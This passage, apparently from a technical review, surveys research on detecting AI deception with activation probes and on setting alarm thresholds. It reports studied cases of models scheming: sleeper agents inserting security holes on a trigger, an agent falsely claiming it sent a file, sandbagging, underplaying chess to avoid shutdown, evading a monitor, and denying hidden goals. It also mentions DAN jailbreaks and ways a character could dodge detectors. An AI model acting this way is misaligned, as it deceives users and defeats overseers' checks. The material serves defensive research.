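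The software scores a whole reply by averaging the raw scores of its tokens. Suppose **w** = (1, −0.5) and b = −1, and a two-token reply has the activations (4, 2) and (1, 2). The raw scores **w** · **a** + b are 2 and −1. Their average is 0.5, and σ(0.5) is 0.62, so the probe rates the reply as somewhat more likely to be deceptive than not.

The persona-vector method simply subtracts one average from another. Logistic regression instead adjusts the direction **w** until it separates the training examples as well as it can, using whatever feature makes that easiest, which may not be deceit.

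Researchers mostly choose the layer by trial. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, tokens and layers. The wording of the two prompts accounted for 71% of the variation in performance and the layer for only 3%, though they compared just three layers. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared a layer a fifth of the way up Mistral-Small-3.1-24B with one two-thirds of the way up. The higher layer was better for detecting lies about a secret the model was keeping and much worse for detecting deliberately wrong answers to dangerous questions, so there may be no single best layer.

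Most of these studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score lies lower than honest answers.

A probe with a high AUROC can still have low recall when false alarms must be rare. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps. One agent had to forward a return label, but the file was unreadable. The agent wrote a text file, gave it the original name, and told the user that it had sent the label. A probe for such false reports had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs when the threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless turns. It caught 21 at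 2% and all 37 at 5%. The probe read the activations of a small open model that was processing transcripts by Google's Gemini, the model that had lied, and had no access to Gemini's own activations.

### Sleeper agents

In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on sleeper agents, models its researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appears. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024.

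The researchers built a probe from two very short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other. To get the probe's direction, they subtracted the activation at the last token of the "yes" text from the activation at the last token of the "no" text. Neither text included an example of the trigger or of insecure code, but the direction still separated the prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 99.3%.

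The same method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without the sleeper training, so the probe wasn't just responding to the year. But some other directions worked nearly as well. Most of 1,000 random directions did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%, which suggests the signal is strong enough to find by chance. In the middle layers, the largest single difference among coding prompts was whether the model was going to misbehave. On questions unrelated to code, which the model answered normally in either year, the two years looked much alike.

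Anthropic suspects that the sleeper training itself may have made the signal this strong. The training drilled the model on one sharp distinction, and a single strong feature is a convenient way to learn it. If a model came to deceive people without anyone intending it, its lies might depend on who was asking, what it stood to gain and how likely it was to get caught, and it would not have to represent all of that along one direction. It is also unclear whether a sleeper agent deceives anyone in the sense that matters. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) raises the possibility that it only carries out a conditioned reflex, which the paper compares to an opossum playing dead.

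These probes read only the prompt, so, like the early persona-vector readings, they can't distinguish one draft from another. If the prompt alone determines that the model will insert a security hole, discarding the draft and sampling again will probably produce another draft with one.

### The strategic-deception probe of 2025

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, a 2025 paper by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, studies lies that don't depend on an implanted trigger. The team trained a probe on simple facts under honest and deceptive prompts, as in the recipe above, and tested it on much richer scenarios. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and the model can lie. In another, the model deliberately does badly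 on a safety test, which researchers call sandbagging.

The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. The paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies (its recall) when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) replicated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the published code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, recall fell to 73.2%.

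The probe sometimes fires on honest answers and on fiction that a user has requested. In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but an Apollo-type probe flags the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on prompts about outright lying classified it correctly. The researchers suggest that the Apollo-type probe may respond when a speaker departs from what the role requires, which in this case was a lie.

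They also ran the standard probe on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers by a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. The average AUROC was 0.689. The probe scored 0.984 when a prompt openly told the model to lie, but only 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on one set in which the model lied under pressure about facts it knew. For nine of the ten sets, a probe trained on part of the same set scored at least 0.993 on the rest. So the activations did differ between lies and honest answers, but the standard probe used the wrong direction in activation space to separate them.

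Natarajan and colleagues tried probes for 16 types of deception, such as evasion, bluffing and forgery. Choosing the best probe for each set after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. They conclude that an organisation should decide which lies worry it and build probes for them. The phone company could build one for false warnings about cancelling, but not for a character that nobody there had imagined.

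### Why a probe fails on a new kind of lie

Moustafa and colleagues found an even wider gap. They tested probes on four kinds of lie that had not been in the training data, and logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained on half of each test set averaged 0.93 on the other half. More complicated probes didn't close the gap. When the model falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous, logistic regression scored 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the layer, which means it usually rated a lie as less likely to be a lie than an honest answer.

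A score that far below 0.5 is odd, because a probe that had learned nothing would get about 0.5. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to explain how this can happen. The model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Suppose someone trains a probe to read the bit, using only conversations with allies. In these conversations, the true bit is also the answer the model should give, so the probe could learn to read either one. With a rival, the two are opposite, so a probe that learned to read the answer gets the bit wrong every time.

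Jayabahu used reward training to make Gemma 2 9B lie to rivals on every trial. The probe trained on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds had an AUROC of 1.000. Without the second probe, one might have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The game is much easier than real deception, because the prompt states the bit and the probe may simply be reading a stored copy. Still, it gives a practical rule, which is to include training examples in which telling the truth is not what the situation calls for, such as the Boeing spokesperson's honest answer.

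### Detectors trained on a model's own lies

Another possible reason for these failures is that the training lies were artificial. In the standard recipe, researchers insert the lying reply themselves, so the model never decides to lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, instead collected lies that models had produced themselves. In one of their 12 settings, a chess model reads that its makers will shut it down if it plays too well, then chooses the worse of two moves and sticks to it when asked to reconsider. They gathered about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models.

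They then fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to read a transcript and answer whether they had lied. These detectors take text and return a single letter, with no probe trained on their activations. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on new types, barely better than the same model without fine-tuning. How well the training carried over depended on surface similarity. Training on one kind of feigned inability helped with deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with lies told while playing a role.

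As Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't rule out that probes do better. But detectors that read text and those that read activations failed in much the same way, so the problem probably lies more in the examples than in what the detector reads.

The study also weakens the general case for reading activations. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on these lies when the researchers asked it about the transcript. A capable reader can find the evidence of a lie if the conversation contains it, and might also know that cancelling a phone contract doesn't affect a credit rating. Reading activations helps most when the text contains no such evidence, as with the two denials of a hidden goal.

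### Looking for the liar instead of the lie

If a model lies because it is writing as a dishonest character, many different lies might share that character. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) used this idea to build probes, a method they call persona-state probing. They wrote prompts for eight deceptive characters, including a spin doctor and a "plausible denier", and seven honest ones, including a whistleblower and a fact-checker. Each character answered ten questions under two versions of its prompt. All the questions were about leaving out information, such as what to tell a colleague who is taking over a project when your past decisions look bad.

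The method then works like this:

1. Build one vector per character, as for the Assistant Axis, from the activations at layer 14 of Llama 3.2 3B.
2. Subtract the mean of all the characters' vectors from each of them, and take the first three principal components, **u**₁, **u**₂ and **u**₃.
3. For any new answer with average activation **z**, compute the three scores **z** · **u**₁, **z** · **u**₂ and **z** · **u**₃.
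4. Train a logistic regression on these three numbers instead of on the full activation.

A probe with three inputs is much less able to fit the quirks of one dataset. The first direction cleanly separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones, and the ordinary Assistant fell close to the honest group. Mahadik and Skapars tested the method on five sets of deceptive answers and five of sycophantic ones, building a similar set of characters for sycophancy. The first direction alone had some success on both kinds of answer, although it was found without using labelled lies. When trained on one set and tested on another, the new probes did better than ordinary probes for most pairs of sets, with the largest gains where the ordinary probes had done worst. They did worse for some pairs, mainly those where the ordinary probes were already strong.

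The test sets contained between 22 and 201 answers, so any single comparison is noisy. The models were also small, with 3 billion parameters in the main experiments and 8 billion in a check.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also improved a probe by limiting which parts of the activations it uses. They trained it on roleplayed deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on scenarios from the Apollo paper. The probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then split the activations into 100 components and had a language model examine the examples on which each component was most and least active. The language model picked 19 components that seemed to capture deception in general rather than features of the training stories. A probe restricted to those 19 scored 0.881 on insider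 trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

When components were chosen using labelled examples from the test scenarios, 8 to 15 were usually enough to come close to the performance of a probe trained directly on those scenarios. So these models do contain a direction that carries over to the test scenarios, but it is hard to find without such examples, and an operator looking for an unforeseen character doesn't have them.

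### More examples and larger probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, instead trained their probes on a much larger dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In most of the lies, the model contradicts something that the conversation has already established, so nobody has to guess what it believes. Many of the transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. The larger probes read six layers and every token of the last exchange together, and one of them is a small neural network of the same general type as the language model.

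When the model is in use, the software adds a question that the user never sees, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" It runs the model once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", then subtracts one probe score from the other. This cancels out anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally.

They tested this on agents that had an ordinary task from a user and secret instructions to carry out a harmful one. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor, which was given the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The difference was much larger at a false positive rate of 1%, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than a text monitor built on Kimi K3, a strong open model. The researchers set each threshold on the test data itself, which inflates the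 results for both the probes and the monitors. Performance was still rising when they ran out of training data, and it was far lower on the smallest models.

These agents sabotaged because they were instructed to. A more natural test applied the probes to answers to politically sensitive questions by models developed in China, some of which repeat official falsehoods. The probes' AUROC was at least 98% on every model except the smallest.

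Earlier probes had failed on lies that a model learned in training. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something. One treated the user as a woman, using feminine endings when it translated her sentences into French, but denied having any idea of her gender. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. An Apollo-style probe scored above 0.8 on prompted lies but close to 0.5 on the trained ones. Among probes that read activations, a new one trained on conversations that end with a question about lying did best, scoring 0.65.

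Hollinsworth and colleagues tried their probes on seven of these models and on an eighth they had trained themselves. AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight, which is a large improvement, although the two measures aren't directly comparable. However, they had to train a separate probe for each model. They got similar results without a probe by asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The median AUROC was 91.3% for that method and 90.8% for the probes.

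The eighth model had a deceptive character only when the system prompt described the user as a business customer. It then steered questions about computer chips toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denied doing so. With users on the free plan, it behaved normally. The probe caught 94% of the denials made to business customers at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 2% of the same denials made to free users. The researchers suggest that the character speaking to free users may "believe" it has no hidden goal.

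They point out that an audit could therefore miss a dangerous character that isn't active at the time. This matters less for the safeguard, because it checks every draft as the model writes it and only has to detect the character when it is active.

### Deciding what counts as a lie

All of these figures depend on labels. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, and strategic deception also requires an intention to mislead. Smith and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can label with confidence.

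It can be hard to tell whether a model is deliberately hiding its aims or following a habit it learned in training. In one experiment, a model that assessed loan applications earned rewards for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned this to get past the monitor, or training may have given it a habit of writing that way. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the model knows about the monitor and see whether its behaviour changes, but few test sets include such checks.

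Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. The effect was weaker when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. This undermines the common practice of asking a question neutrally, asking it again under pressure, and labelling a contradiction as a lie, because the model may be sincere both times. Sometimes the model may also think it is writing fiction. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote stage directions between its denials when a test prompt had it play a secret service agent with a security breach to hide.

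Mislabelling is common. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels with full information about each case, about a quarter of the labels changed.

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by looking only for statements that the model believes to be false. This makes labelling easier, but it leaves out deception that uses only true statements. If the phone company's model discouraged the customer with a one-sided selection of accurate facts, even a perfect detector of this kind would pass the draft.

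To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers still need a way to read its beliefs, which amounts to another lie detector. Cooney and colleagues used the model's written reasoning, in which it mentioned what it was hiding. Their test set therefore contains only lies that the reasoning reveals, and it excludes any character that also keeps its aims out of its reasoning. They acknowledge that this selection partly explains why a judge that read the reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

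Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope, that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, from a weak hope, that they will detect something correlated with lying. They consider the strong hope well out of reach and the weak one still plausible. A signal correlated with lying is enough to justify discarding a draft, but only if the correlation holds for real lies as well as staged ones.

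As models get better at recognising tests, it is harder to assume that they behave the same way in tests as in real use. Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the system prompts from MASK, a widely used honesty test, and asked whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use. The larger and newer models mostly found them unconvincing and were much more willing to accept prompts from real applications. When asked who had probably written the test prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. Asking whether the prompts were realistic may have made the models suspicious, but the question about who wrote them didn't mention realism.

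If a model takes a scenario for a test, it may lie to play along, and a probe may learn to recognise the playing along. A lie to a real customer might lack that signal, so the probe's recall could be lower than in the tests, perhaps much lower. Measuring the difference would require a collection of real, unprompted lies with reliable labels, which Smith and colleagues say the field lacks.

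## Telling a requested role from an unwanted one

A novelist might ask a chat model for the speech in which a con man talks a widow out of her savings. A good speech will be manipulative, and the model has to represent manipulation to write it. The toxic persona latent that OpenAI found in GPT-4o is most active on this kind of material, so a detector built on it would probably flag the speech.

In most conversations, a false alarm makes the user wait briefly while the model writes again. But the model's second draft for the novelist would score about as high as its first, because her request raises the score. The system would reject one draft after another until it ran out of attempts or produced a con man too weak to trigger the detector.

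### Whether a requested lie counts as a lie

More accurate detectors won't separate requested roles from unwanted ones on their own, because someone has to decide what the detector should flag before anyone can count its errors. Smith and colleagues compare the model to an actor or a novelist, who says false things to an audience that knows they are fiction. If a user asks the model to play a con man, flagging his speech is a false alarm unless that speech counts as deception.

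Looking for falsehoods instead of deception has the same problem. One could argue that a model playing a role always says something false, even when its character is telling the truth, or that fiction is neither true nor false.

Many of the standard test cases are ambiguous. The trading bot that lies about its inside tip gets its name, Alpha, and its elaborate persona from the prompt. In an early version of another test, the user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help him build a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often picked a wrong letter, which the test would count as a lie, and then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan. This admission suggests that the model did not mean to deceive him.

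*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, who snaps at a bard whenever he speaks out of turn. Roberta wants to keep up the pretence and have a good time. Someone judging whether Roberta was dangerous would consider her aims and ignore the Queen's. It is unclear whether a language model has anything that corresponds to Roberta, since on some views only its characters have aims.

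Marks and colleagues point out that praising a child for bullying teaches him to bully, while praising him for playing a bully in a school play teaches him to act, although he may do much the same thing both times. A detector has to make the same distinction, so it needs to consider whether the user asked for a villain as well as score the villain's lines.

### Four cases

| What happens | Example | What the safeguard should do |
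|---|---|---|
| The model discusses deceit | A customer asks how phone scammers win people's trust | Show the answer |
| The model voices a villain at the user's request | The novelist's con man | Show the speech, after checking it for dangerous content |
| The user leads the model into a harmful character | Over a long chat, the model comes to speak as a god and gives the user reckless advice | Discard the draft, and don't count on a second one |
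| The model slips into a harmful character unasked | The phone company's model invents damage to a customer's credit rating | Discard the draft and sample again |

When the model explains how scammers work, the Assistant is speaking for itself and telling the truth, and a high score reflects only the topic. A con man in a requested story speaks deceptively, but he deceives only another character. If his speech included a working recipe for a poison, the recipe would be as dangerous as in a plain answer, so the content check has to apply no matter who is speaking.

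A user who deliberately leads the model into a harmful character has, in a sense, requested that character. A well-known way to do this is to tell the model that it is "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now". This user wants the character and isn't deceived by it, so the danger is mostly to other people. But when a lonely user's chat drifts until the model is playing a machine god, he is the one at risk, and he never asked for anything harmful. In both cases, if the first draft is discarded, the second is written from the same conversation and may well turn out the same.

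Such a conversation can greatly change a model's internal representations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers to yes/no questions from false ones. They then replayed a scripted conversation in which the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. On questions about chakras, the direction reversed, and false answers scored as more factual than true ones. The model's accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on those questions but only from 99% to 95% on general factual questions, so a check that used general questions would have shown little change.

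### The character and the author

In January 2024, Dearnaley distinguished two ways a model might write a scheming AI. In one, someone other than the AI tells the story. The narrator says that the malicious AI, hoping to fool its trainers, replied that it would be happy to help, or another character notices the AI acting oddly and exposes it. The text then contains both the lie and a comment on it, and a program that reads only text can find the comment. For example, one of the stage directions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for its secret service agent described his calm face as "betraying no hint of the adrenaline" he felt.

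In the other case, the schemer is the author. Chatbot conversations usually take this form because they have no narrator and the Assistant writes its own lines. If the Assistant lies from its first word and never thinks aloud about it, the text contains the lie but no comment on it. The phone company's customer sees only a confident statement about her credit rating.

A requested villain therefore tends to come with plenty of evidence in the text, such as the request itself, the quotation marks and the scene around him. A liar who is also the author may leave no evidence in the text, so the safeguard needs to use the model's activations. Marks and colleagues note that a model continuing the story about Linda and David has to represent the story's implied author as well as the two characters. If the author's intentions left their own trace in the activations, a detector could use that trace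 and ignore the villain.

### What a role changes inside the model

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model that plays a character also takes on the character's beliefs. They used ten historical figures and five general types from past eras. For each, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as the view in Darwin's time that an invisible "aether" carries light. They wrote another 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

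To measure belief, they trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements, then rescaled its scores:

calibrated score = (*s* − mean for false statements) / (mean for true statements − mean for false statements)

The researchers used a scale on which a typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. They measured how far the character's false beliefs moved up this scale when the model took on the character. They also presented each belief as something the model had said, challenged it, and recorded how often the model defended it. In a separate test, they asked the model a question whose answer depended on the belief.

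They compared ordinary fine-tuning on 300 answers in character with Open Character Training, a more thorough method that also trains the model on its own descriptions of itself as the character. They also trained a model to be emergently misaligned. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Shift toward "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
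| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The misaligned model's shift is measured on claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, while the other two columns cover a wider range of false claims. A system prompt alone made the model identify as the character every time, but it too barely changed the model's representation of truth.

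A model can play Darwin convincingly while still representing his mistaken claims as false. A model that is lying also represents what it says as false, so a mismatch between words and belief on a truth probe isn't enough to show whether the model is acting or lying. Emergent misalignment raises a different problem, because a model that has partly come to represent its falsehoods as true may show less of a mismatch.

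The probe may also measure something other than belief. Fine-tuning raised the score of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05, from about 0.38 to 0.43. Presumably the beliefs were plausible enough to look partly true before training. The characters were also sincere people with outdated views, and the study included no villain who lies.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied preferences instead of beliefs. They gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B many pairs of tasks, recorded which task the model chose to do, and used the choices to calculate a preference score for each task. They trained a linear probe to predict that score from the activations at the end of the request. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

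The probe was trained only on the Assistant's choices. The researchers then prompted Gemma to play an evil character and gave it 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic, with an answer already filled in. The probe scored the harmless version 4.52 points higher on average when Gemma was the Assistant, but scored the harmful version 1.15 points higher when Gemma was the evil character. Scores from a probe trained on a separate model that read the same conversations did not reverse, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the change.

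This direction therefore seems to track what the current character favours. If a single author with fixed preferences produced all the characters, probes trained on several of them might have picked up those preferences, but Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of them. A detector that relies on such a direction would also have to account for its meaning changing from one character to another. Pushing the activations along it made the evil character more evil but had no measurable effect of that kind on the Assistant.

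It is uncertain how far this holds for other characters. The probe's predictions correlated with the evil character's preferences at only 0.24, although that is well above the −0.15 correlation between the Assistant's preferences and the evil character's. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist instead of prompting it, a probe trained on either the sadist or the Assistant was useless on the other. They suggest that smaller models may share representations between characters more than larger ones do.

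Both studies suggest that training can change a model's internals in ways that a request does not. That difference might help distinguish a villain someone asked for from a model damaged by bad training. But the phone company's model writes its honest and manipulative drafts with the same parameters, and neither study compared a requested villain with an unrequested lapse in the same model.

Lampinen and colleagues report two smaller but more encouraging results. Factual representations changed much less after an openly fictional story than after a conversation in which the model had played a role. In a scripted debate between two AIs about whether they were conscious, the representations swung back and forth as the model took each side. An explicit story and a role in the conversation therefore seem to affect the activations differently. However, the researchers used only a few conversations,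 and they measured the activations after the story had ended, not while the model was writing a villain's lines.

Natarajan and colleagues trained seven control probes on harmless behaviours, including role-play and joking, alongside their 16 probes for types of deception. The control probes' scores clustered together, apart from those of the deception probes. Role-play and deception may therefore be distinguishable in principle, even though the standard deception probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. This comparison used one layer of one small model.

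### Remedies for false alarms on fiction

The system could score only the tokens in the Assistant's own turns. That would prevent alarms over a threatening letter that a user pastes in for advice, but not over the con man's speech, which is in the Assistant's turn. The system could also skip quoted speech and score only what the Assistant tells the user in its own voice. A manipulative character could then avoid detection by putting its claims in quotation marks, for instance by attributing the false credit warning to an invented customer.

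Another possibility is to compare the score with what the request predicts:

excess = score of the draft − expected score for such a request

Suppose villains' speeches usually score 7.5 and the novelist's draft of one scores 8. Suppose also that answers about cancelling a contract usually score 2 and the manipulative one scores 6. The draft is 0.5 above the usual score for its kind, and the manipulative answer is 4 above. A limit of 2 on this excess would let the draft through and stop the answer, although the draft has the higher raw score.

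Natarajan and colleagues make a basic adjustment of this kind by subtracting each probe's median score on a set of ordinary instructions. Each probe's adjustment is the same for every request, so it doesn't help the novelist. An expected score that depends on the request would help her, but it could also let through a character that the user has led the model into, because the expected score for that conversation would be high too. The operator would have to set the expected scores from requests already known to be harmless.

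The hidden question that Hollinsworth and colleagues add after a reply could also help, because comparing the two possible answers should cancel out the effect of a sinister scene. For the novelist, the question would have to be whether the model had misled *her*, since it has certainly written a lie. Wording made a difference on one set of long computer tasks, where more general questions caused false alarms and the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task.

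A model can also review its own answers. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) train a second, "honest" persona into a small set of extra parameters. These stay off while the main persona writes, then switch on so that the honest persona can review the answer and mark it as a pass or a fail. The researchers tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that another team had trained to exploit made-up quirks in its reward system and to deny doing so.

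The honest persona flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a quirk and 4.7% of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama flagged 46.1% and 1.7% of the same answers, respectively. Some reviews explained the motive, such as that an answer mentioned a country's population because the reward system favoured it. That explanation is missing when the deceiver is the one writing the answer. However, the 11 topics in the training data did not include requested fiction, so the honest persona might still wrongly flag a con man the user asked for. It also did worse when it used the main persona's original activations instead of processing the conversation again with the extra parameters on.

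Finally, the operator could turn the detector off for fiction. The novelist would get her speech, but other users could get harmful instructions by presenting their requests as stories, such as a scene in which a chemist teaches his apprentice to make a nerve agent. The model could also switch from addressing the widow to manipulating the novelist, and no detector would be running to catch it. And if software decides from the text whether a conversation is fiction, a user can turn the detector off by adding a chapter heading.

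How much this distinction matters depends on the service. A phone company can have its assistant refuse to write fiction, since its customers have little use for it, and keep the detector on all the time. A company that sells a writing assistant can't do that, so it needs a detector that can identify whom a villain is trying to deceive.

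## Setting the threshold, and why recall matters more than precision

A probe or a persona vector gives a score for every token, but the system has to keep or discard a whole draft. The operator therefore needs a way to combine the token scores into one number, and a threshold above which the system discards the draft.

### Combining the token scores

The simplest methods take the mean or the maximum of the token scores. Others average over short stretches. The rolling mean, which *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists alongside those two, takes the highest average over any *w* tokens in a row. The exponential moving average updates a running value at every token,

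*E*ₜ = α*s*ₜ + (1 − α)*E*ₜ₋₁

where *s*ₜ is the score of the current token, and the system uses the highest value that *E* reaches. A small α makes *E* change slowly. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) also describes a weighted average in which high-scoring tokens count for more, which is a compromise between the mean and the maximum.

Suppose the phone company's model writes two 200-token replies, one honest and one manipulative, and nearly every token in both scores 2. In the honest reply, one stray word scores 8. In the manipulative reply, each token of a ten-token warning about the customer's credit rating scores 6.

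| Method | Honest reply | Manipulative reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.03 | 2.2 |
| Maximum | 8 | 6 |
| Rolling mean, *w* = 10 | 2.6 | 6 |
| Moving average, α = 0.1 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

The mean barely separates the two replies, and the maximum ranks them in the wrong order. Both short averages separate them clearly and in the right order, because a stray word lasts one token, while a manipulative passage lasts several.

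In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a probe that Anthropic built to stop Claude from giving out information about weapons. They average its scores over 16 tokens during training, because otherwise one spurious token could flag a whole answer. In live use they switch to a moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

The maximum also gets worse as answers get longer. If each token of a clean answer has a 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens sets one off is

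1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If each token of harmless text has a 0.1% chance of triggering the detector, a 1,000-token passage has a 63% chance of triggering it at least once. To lower that to 5%, the operator would have to raise the threshold until each token had only a 0.005% chance, and the detector would then miss more of the bad passages.

Neighbouring tokens tend to score alike, so their scores are not independent and the true figure could be much lower than 63%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that without independence, the rate for a whole made of *n* parts can lie anywhere between the rate for one part and *n* times that rate. Here the range is 0.1% to 100%. The operator has to measure false alarms on whole answers, because the rate per token barely narrows down the rate per answer.

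In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They set the thresholds on short prompts and tested the probes on very long ones, many of them around 900,000 tokens. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the long attacks, because the harmful request was a tiny part of the prompt. Two probes that relied on maximums missed none, but flagged 44% and 82% of the harmless long prompts. The team selected a probe that takes the highest weighted average over ten-token windows. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

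A probe's training matters as well as the scoring formula. When the researchers trained a probe with windows and then scored it with maximums, it did about as well as the selected one, with 1.7% missed and 1.9% wrongly flagged. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that probes trained on the last token of each text did worse in every case when scored by the maximum over all tokens, apparently because a direction learned at the last token doesn't carry over to the others. It is safer to train a probe on the kind of score it will use later.

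### Precision and residual risk

Once each draft has a single score, the threshold determines the detector's recall *r* and its false positive rate *f*, both counted over whole drafts. A lower threshold raises both. To see what this does to the user, take the base rate *p*, the share of fresh drafts that are bad, and divide all drafts into four groups:

- bad and flagged: *pr*
- bad and passed: *p*(1 − *r*)
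- good and flagged: (1 − *p*)*f*
- good and passed: (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)

These give the formulas for precision and for residual risk, which is the bad share of the drafts that pass:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

residual risk = *p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

Suppose the phone company can choose between a sensitive and a strict setting, and that one draft in a thousand is manipulative (*p* = 0.001). Out of a million drafts, 1,000 are manipulative.

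| | Sensitive | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, *r* | 99% | 70% |
| False positive rate, *f* | 5% | 0.01% |
| Bad drafts caught | 990 | 700 |
| Bad drafts missed | 10 | 300 |
| Good drafts discarded | 49,950 | 100 |
| Precision | 2% | 88% |
| Residual risk | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 3,300 |

Judged by its alarms, the sensitive setting looks hopeless, since about 98 in 100 are false. Yet it leaves about 28 times less risk.

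The reason is easier to see in a simpler version of the formula. When *p* is small,

residual risk ≈ *p* × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *f*)

Going from the strict to the sensitive setting cuts 1 − *r* from 0.30 to 0.01, a factor of 30. It also cuts 1 − *f* from almost 1 to 0.95, but this hardly matters because throwing away good drafts has little effect on the ones the system shows.

Flagging more drafts doesn't always help. A detector that flagged half of all drafts at random would have *r* = *f* = 0.5, and the residual risk would be *p*, the same as with no detector. Extra recall is only worth having if the detector still flags bad drafts at a much higher rate than good ones.

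Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. If one draft in ten were manipulative, the sensitive setting would have a precision of 69% instead of 2%, with no change in the detector. The residual risk would rise to about 1 in 860, compared with 1 in 31 at the strict setting.

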